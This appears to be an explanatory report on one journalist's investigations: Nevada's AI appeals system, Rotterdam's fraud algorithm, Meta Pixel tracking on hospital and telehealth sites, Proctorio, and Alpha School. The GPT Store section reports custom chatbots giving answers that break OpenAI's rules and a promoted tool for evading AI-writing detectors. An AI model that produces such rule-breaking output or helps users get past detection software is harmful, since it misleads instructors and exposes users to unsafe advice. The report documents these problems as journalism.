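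The launch took much longer than the few months officials had expected. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong law or failed to use all the documents. In March 2026, when the launch was still weeks away, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that, according to the head of the state employment agency, staff had fixed both problems. The contract requires nine in ten of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. The agency expected human review to add 10 to 30 minutes per case, but referees working without AI could finish the simplest cases in 10, so Shah's doubt about the time savings looks right for at least those cases.

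Nevada has probably launched the system since then. *Wrong answers, faster*, an undated opinion column in The Nevada Independent, describes it as in use and criticizes the lack of an opt-out for claimants.

### Rotterdam and the usual refusal

Toledo's police gave Feathers their logs but not the manuals. Public bodies often release records of how they used software but withhold details of how it works. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes a rare exception, in which other reporters had obtained such details.

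Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and WIRED asked governments across Europe about algorithms that look for welfare fraud. Only Rotterdam gave them the model file, after a year of negotiation. It also sent them the training data by accident, inside the source code of some charts. With the model, the data and the code, the reporters could measure how much a single fact, such as being a parent, changed someone's risk score. They found that the algorithm discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Rotterdam had stopped using it in 2021, two years before the public learned how it worked.

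American reporters rarely obtain the code or training data behind government algorithms. Feathers wrote that agencies regularly refused his requests by claiming trade secrets, and that in most cases he hadn't asked for code or training data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, had spent years requesting records on Fraudcaster, a program that cities and states use to detect benefits fraud. Some agencies never replied. Others released contracts that required the vendor to run validation tests, but when the nonprofit asked for the results, agencies stalled or said they were confidential. Feathers didn't count requests and refusals, so his column doesn't give a refusal rate.

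This secrecy matters most to people who lose money. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M, told Feathers that people can't challenge a cut in their benefits unless they know exactly why it was made. In Michigan, a fraud-detection system called MiDAS wrongly denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people, and Feathers put its error rate at 93 percent. Ten years after its launch, lawyers for some of those people had learned most of what they knew about it from lawsuits and still weren't sure they had seen the actual algorithm.

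Attempts to force disclosure by law had mostly failed by then. In 2021 more than 30 Michigan legislators sponsored a bill that would have made the state hire an independent expert to audit MiDAS's code, but it never got out of committee.

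## Software tests and interviews

Feathers could investigate hospital websites without a public-records request because their tracking code runs in each visitor's browser, where anyone with the right tools can see what it sends. The Markup published the investigation in June 2022 and, in *Investigations and Tools*, credits it to Feathers, Simon Fondrie-Teitler, Angie Waller and Surya Mattu.

### How the team recorded the data

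A tracking pixel is code on a web page that sends data about visitors to another company. The team studied the Meta Pixel, which belongs to Facebook's parent company. It logs the pages people visit, the buttons they click and some of what they type into forms. Website owners install it to learn how well their Facebook and Instagram ads work and to aim ads at past visitors.

Mattu, a data engineer, had built Blacklight, a tool that checks websites for trackers. He used it to find the pixel on 30 percent of the 100,000 most popular sites, according to Blum's *How a news investigation shed light on potential patient privacy violations*. Blacklight doesn't examine the data a pixel sends, so The Markup worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to collect that data. Volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded what the pixel sent from their computers to Meta, and 5,447 people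 had joined by late April 2022, according to The Markup's *How We Built a Meta Pixel Inspector* (2022). Waller wrote that account with Mattu, Fondrie-Teitler and Micha Gorelick, as she notes in *Pixel Hunt*.

Fondrie-Teitler, an infrastructure engineer, was reading a list of sites that sent names and phone numbers to Facebook when he noticed MyChart, a portal where patients book appointments and see test results. He had once worked on compliance with HIPAA, the federal law that limits how hospitals share patients' information, and he thought it looked like a problem. Feathers told Blum that he was "not a technical person" and couldn't have done the investigation without Fondrie-Teitler. He said that early on he booked an appointment with a doctor in Chicago, then contacted the doctor to explain what the hospital's site had sent to Facebook. The pixel was gone within a couple of days. After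 that, the team documented everything before contacting anyone.

The volunteers' data covered only the sites they visited, so the reporters also tested Newsweek's top 100 American hospitals. They counted a hospital only if clicking a button such as "Schedule online" sent Facebook information that identified the doctor. Thirty-three qualified. Many others had pixels that recorded which doctors' pages people viewed, but the team left them out because patients had to book by phone. The count is so conservative for those 100 hospitals, but it can't be extended to hospitals nationwide. Feathers called the choice of hospitals "obviously not perfect".

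The team also found the pixel inside the password-protected portals of seven health systems. At five of them, the volunteers' data showed that the pixel sent real patients' information to Facebook, including the names of medications and descriptions of allergic reactions.

### From a click to Facebook

The Markup's *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites* (2022) describes a test at Scripps Memorial Hospital. The reporters filled in a form to book a doctor and clicked "Finish Booking". The click triggered the pixel, which made the browser send Meta's servers the doctor's name and field of medicine, along with the name, email address, phone number, city and postcode from the form. The browser also sent the computer's IP address, which companies can generally link to a person or household.

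The pixel had hashed those personal details, using a formula to turn each one into a string of letters and numbers. But the same email address always produces the same string, so Meta can hash its own users' addresses and look for a match. The reporters reversed most of their own hashed details with a free online tool. If a visitor is logged in to Facebook, some browsers also attach a cookie, a small file that links the visit to the person's account.

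Unlike the test data at Scripps, the details sent from Piedmont Healthcare in Georgia belonged to a real patient. After the patient, one of the volunteers, logged in to MyChart, the pixel sent Facebook the patient's name, the doctor's name and the time of the next appointment. In a test at University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center, Facebook received the search term "pregnancy termination" and a doctor's name.

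The reporters proved that the data left the browser for Facebook, but not that Meta stored it or used it to target ads. Meta's spokesperson, Dale Hogan, said that when the company's filters detect potentially sensitive health data, they remove it before it can enter the ad systems. Meta had told New York regulators that its filter was "not yet operating with complete accuracy", and an earlier investigation by The Markup and the newsroom Reveal found that the filter had failed to block information about appointments at anti-abortion clinics. Those failures make it plausible, but don't prove, that some hospital data got through. Meta may not have known either, since one of its engineers testified in March 2022 that they would be surprised if any single person at the company could say conclusively where the data from one account went, according to The Markup's *Meta Faces Mounting Questions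 from Congress on Health Data Privacy* (2022).

### Replies and removals

Most of the hospitals didn't answer the reporters' questions or explain why they had installed the pixel. Houston Methodist, which gave the fullest defence, said it didn't regard the data as protected health information because a person who clicks "Schedule Appointment" may never finish booking or may be booking for a relative. But David Holtzman, a former federal privacy adviser, said that HIPAA protects identifiable health information once someone has indicated that they want an appointment. He thought the sharing was "quite likely" a violation but couldn't say for certain. Houston Methodist removed the pixel several days after replying.

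By 15 September 2022, 28 of the 33 hospitals had removed the pixel from their booking pages or blocked it from sending patients' information. Some did so soon after hearing from the reporters, so the investigation almost certainly caused many of these changes. The sharing may still have continued, because a website can also send data to Meta from its own servers, which a browser test can't detect.

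Novant Health, in North Carolina, told 1.3 million patients that it had misconfigured its pixel. It later added that Meta "generally" filtered out sensitive medical information and had told Novant there was nothing to return or destroy. At least five health systems sent breach notices to a combined 6.4 million patients, according to The Markup (2023). These patients' data may have reached outside companies, but the notices don't establish that it did in every case.

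Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 20 October 2022. His office published his seven questions in *Warner Expresses Concern Over Meta's Collection of Sensitive Health Information* (2022). One was whether Meta had ever used pixel data to inform targeted ads, which Warner described only as an allegation. Responding to The Markup's *Senator Questions Zuckerberg About Facebook's Collection of "Sensitive Health Information"* (2022), Meta said its rules forbid advertisers to send sensitive information and that its system tries to filter it out.

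That December, the federal health department announced that organisations covered by HIPAA couldn't use trackers that transmit protected health information without patients' consent or a signed agreement with the tracking company. A federal judge in Texas struck down part of this guidance in *American Hospital Association v. Becerra* (2024). The ruling concerned public pages that people can visit without logging in, so the legal case against trackers is now clearer for those inside patient portals.

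### The telehealth investigation

Katie Palmer, a reporter at STAT, noticed that more and more online health companies were using quizzes to ask people medical questions. She ran some of their sites through Blacklight, found an unusually large number of trackers and approached The Markup. She, Feathers and Fondrie-Teitler discussed the project in *How journalists found that some telehealth startups share patient information*, published by AHCJ, an association of health journalists. They chose companies that mostly treat particular conditions, such as migraine, and left out those offering general care.

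In October and November 2022 the team signed up with 50 companies under a fictional identity and filled in their forms. They read the outgoing data with a tool built into Google's Chrome browser. The Markup's *Out Of Control* (2022) gives these results:

| What the site sent to at least one large technology company | Sites, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Addresses of the pages visited, with the visitor's IP address | 49 |
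| Identifying details such as a name, email address or phone number | 35 |
| News that the visitor had put a product or prescription in the cart, or had checked out | 25 |
| Answers to medical questions | 13 |

The exception in the first row was Amazon Clinic. The headline figure of 49 covers the least detailed kind of data, but that data still matters because a visit to a site that treats only one condition reveals a lot about the visitor's health. The figure of 13 is more serious. Workit Health, which treats addiction, sent Facebook answers about self-harm and drug use along with the person's name, email address and phone number. All these counts are minimums, since the team didn't test every page.

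Repeated tests helped the reporters check companies' statements. Cerebral, a mental health company, said it was removing identifying information from the data its Meta Pixel collected. On 7 December the team found the pixel still sending Facebook hashed names and answers to some of Cerebral's questions. The privacy officer at Calibrate, a weight-loss company, said it sent no health information from its eligibility form to the platforms. When the reporters showed otherwise, she said the pixel was a duplicate that the company should have removed months earlier. Feathers told AHCJ that he was most alarmed by how little the companies understood about their own websites.

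This time the team tried to find out what happened to the data after it was sent. They logged in to test accounts on Facebook, TikTok and Twitter while using the health sites, then asked the platforms for copies of their data. On RexMD, which prescribes erectile dysfunction drugs, a Meta Pixel had collected the name of the drug, an email address and a date of birth. Facebook's copy listed only ten "interactions" with generic labels, and TikTok's showed no data, although its tracker had collected some of the same information. The team couldn't confirm whether or how the platforms used the data. The platforms said they don't allow ads that target people by health condition. Snap paused data collection from the sites while it investigated.

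Some of the sharing was probably legal. Many telehealth companies act as go-betweens for medical practices, and HIPAA may protect an answer a patient gives to the doctor but not the same answer given on the company's website. At least 12 of the companies still advertised themselves as "HIPAA-compliant". Several argued that online advertising helps people find care. Monument, which treats alcohol addiction, said it sent the minimum data needed to measure whether its ads worked.

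In February 2023 a bipartisan group of senators cited the investigation in letters to three telehealth companies. The Federal Trade Commission had just reached a $1.5 million settlement with GoodRx, which offers drug discounts and telehealth, according to The Markup's *Senators Launch Inquiry into Telehealth Companies for Tracking and Monetizing Personal Data* (2023). In 2024 the commission brought cases against Cerebral and Monument over health data shared for advertising, and both companies settled.

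### The GPT Store review

In September 2024 Feathers reviewed OpenAI's GPT Store for the Gizmodo article *Porn Generators, Cheating Tools, and 'Expert' Medical Advice*. The store offers custom versions of ChatGPT that users have set up with their own instructions. He looked at what the front page promoted and searched for terms such as "NSFW". He found more than 100 chatbots that appeared to break OpenAI's rules on sexual content, cheating, medical advice and other subjects.

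Feathers was looking for violations, so the total shows that they were easy to find, but not what share of the store broke the rules. On 2 September the front page promoted BypassGPT, a tool for getting past software that detects AI writing, which people had used more than 50,000 times. Most of the evidence was how the chatbots were advertised, and a chatbot advertised as a lawyer might still refuse to give legal advice.

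OpenAI said it had acted against chatbots that broke its rules, and that it finds such chatbots through automated systems, human review and user reports. After Gizmodo sent its list, the porn generators, deepfake tools and betting advisers disappeared from the store, but many of the cheating tools and medical chatbots remained.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) sent prompts to 782 such chatbots in three categories: romance, cybersecurity and academic work. Of these chatbots, 58.7 percent gave at least one answer that broke OpenAI's rules. The researchers chose categories where violations were likely, so this isn't a rate for the whole store either. They found that most violations came from OpenAI's underlying models and that customisation tended to make them worse. OpenAI therefore couldn't have solved the problem just by removing badly labelled chatbots.

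### Exam-monitoring software

Feathers had combined interviews with software tests before, at Motherboard. In 2020 he and Janus Rose wrote about Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University whose professors required him to use Proctorio during exams. The software tracks students' eye and head movements through the webcam, records sound and tracks the mouse, then flags anything it classifies as suspicious for the instructor, according to an excerpt on PogoWasRight. Motherboard published follow-ups in its *Exam Surveillance* series in 2021, and Feathers probably wrote the two described here.

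One Motherboard investigation compared Proctorio's list of prominent customers with what those customers said. Duke University told Motherboard that it had never had a contract with the company. Proctorio removed Duke and six other names from its homepage and said it had done so before Motherboard contacted it, but a screenshot proved that this was false.

In the other article, Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*, Lucy Satheesan, a student and software researcher, examined the code of Proctorio's browser extension. She found that its face-detection files had the same names as files from OpenCV, a free software library, and performed identically to them on the same faces. She then tested the OpenCV models on nearly 11,000 faces. They failed to detect 57 percent of the Black faces and 40 percent of the white ones. A security researcher consulted by Motherboard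 reproduced her analysis.

Those failure rates probably don't match what happened in exams, where a student usually faces the webcam directly. The gap between Black and white faces is better evidence, and it fits complaints from Black students that the software couldn't detect their faces. The software often flags students for review when it misses their faces, as *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) explains. Proctorio said that public reports didn't fully capture how its technology worked, but it wouldn't say whether it had adjusted the OpenCV models. It had earlier said that no partner institution had told it of racial bias.

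### Interviews about Alpha School

Feathers relied on interviews for his October 2025 WIRED article on Alpha School. Students there spend about two hours a day on academic software and the rest of the day in workshops. Adults called guides encourage them but generally don't teach academic subjects.

Feathers interviewed more than a dozen former employees, students and parents. Former guides said the school's approach followed software metrics and, at times, the whims of its billionaire co-founder, Joe Liemandt. Many asked him not to name them because they feared the consequences. According to FlowingData, one parent, Kristine Barrios, said the school had left glaring gaps in her child's education and then seemed to punish the child for failing.

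Interviews like these can reveal motives and experiences that software doesn't record. Toledo's camera logs showed how long police kept each feed open but not why, whereas a former guide can explain what the school was trying to achieve. An app can log the extra hours a child spends on lessons, but a person has to report that the child was in tears. Parents did so at a 2023 meeting with Alpha employees, according to the 2026 CNN report *'What if I told you this school had no teachers?'* by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson.

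A dozen or so interviews can't show how common such experiences are, especially when many of the people interviewed have left. CNN found parents with opposite views of one campus in Brownsville, Texas. Jessica Lopez withdrew her two daughters in 2024 and said they were behind when they entered public school. Jennifer Gabler said her three children, who enrolled in March 2023, were still there and thriving, and that her youngest had made rapid progress in reading within weeks. But she wanted a teacher who knew the material to step in when a child got stuck.

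Alpha told CNN that its schools don't cause anxiety, and that Brownsville's early model, a hybrid with homeschooling, had been "confusing and ineffective" and bore no resemblance to the current school. This is a reasonable objection to judging Alpha today by complaints from 2023, but in making it Alpha conceded that the early model didn't work well.

Alpha says its students learn twice as fast as their peers and gave CNN results from a national test on which they outperformed other students. Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT, objected that most children who take that test go to public schools, while Alpha charges between $10,000 and $75,000 a year. He thought a comparison with other elite private schools would be fairer. MacKenzie Price, another co-founder, told Texas Standard in *AI school offers challenge to public education* that Alpha is "very transparent" about its results.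 Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told CNN that Alpha refuses to let independent researchers evaluate its claims. Alpha says it has hired its own experts to assess outcomes.

State officials had to decide without that research when Alpha applied to open publicly funded charter schools. Arizona approved an online version in 2024, but several other states refused. The Texas State Board of Education, which had approved most charter applications over the previous decade, also turned Alpha down. Keven Ellis, a Republican member, said he was "a little skeptical of those types of gains", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).
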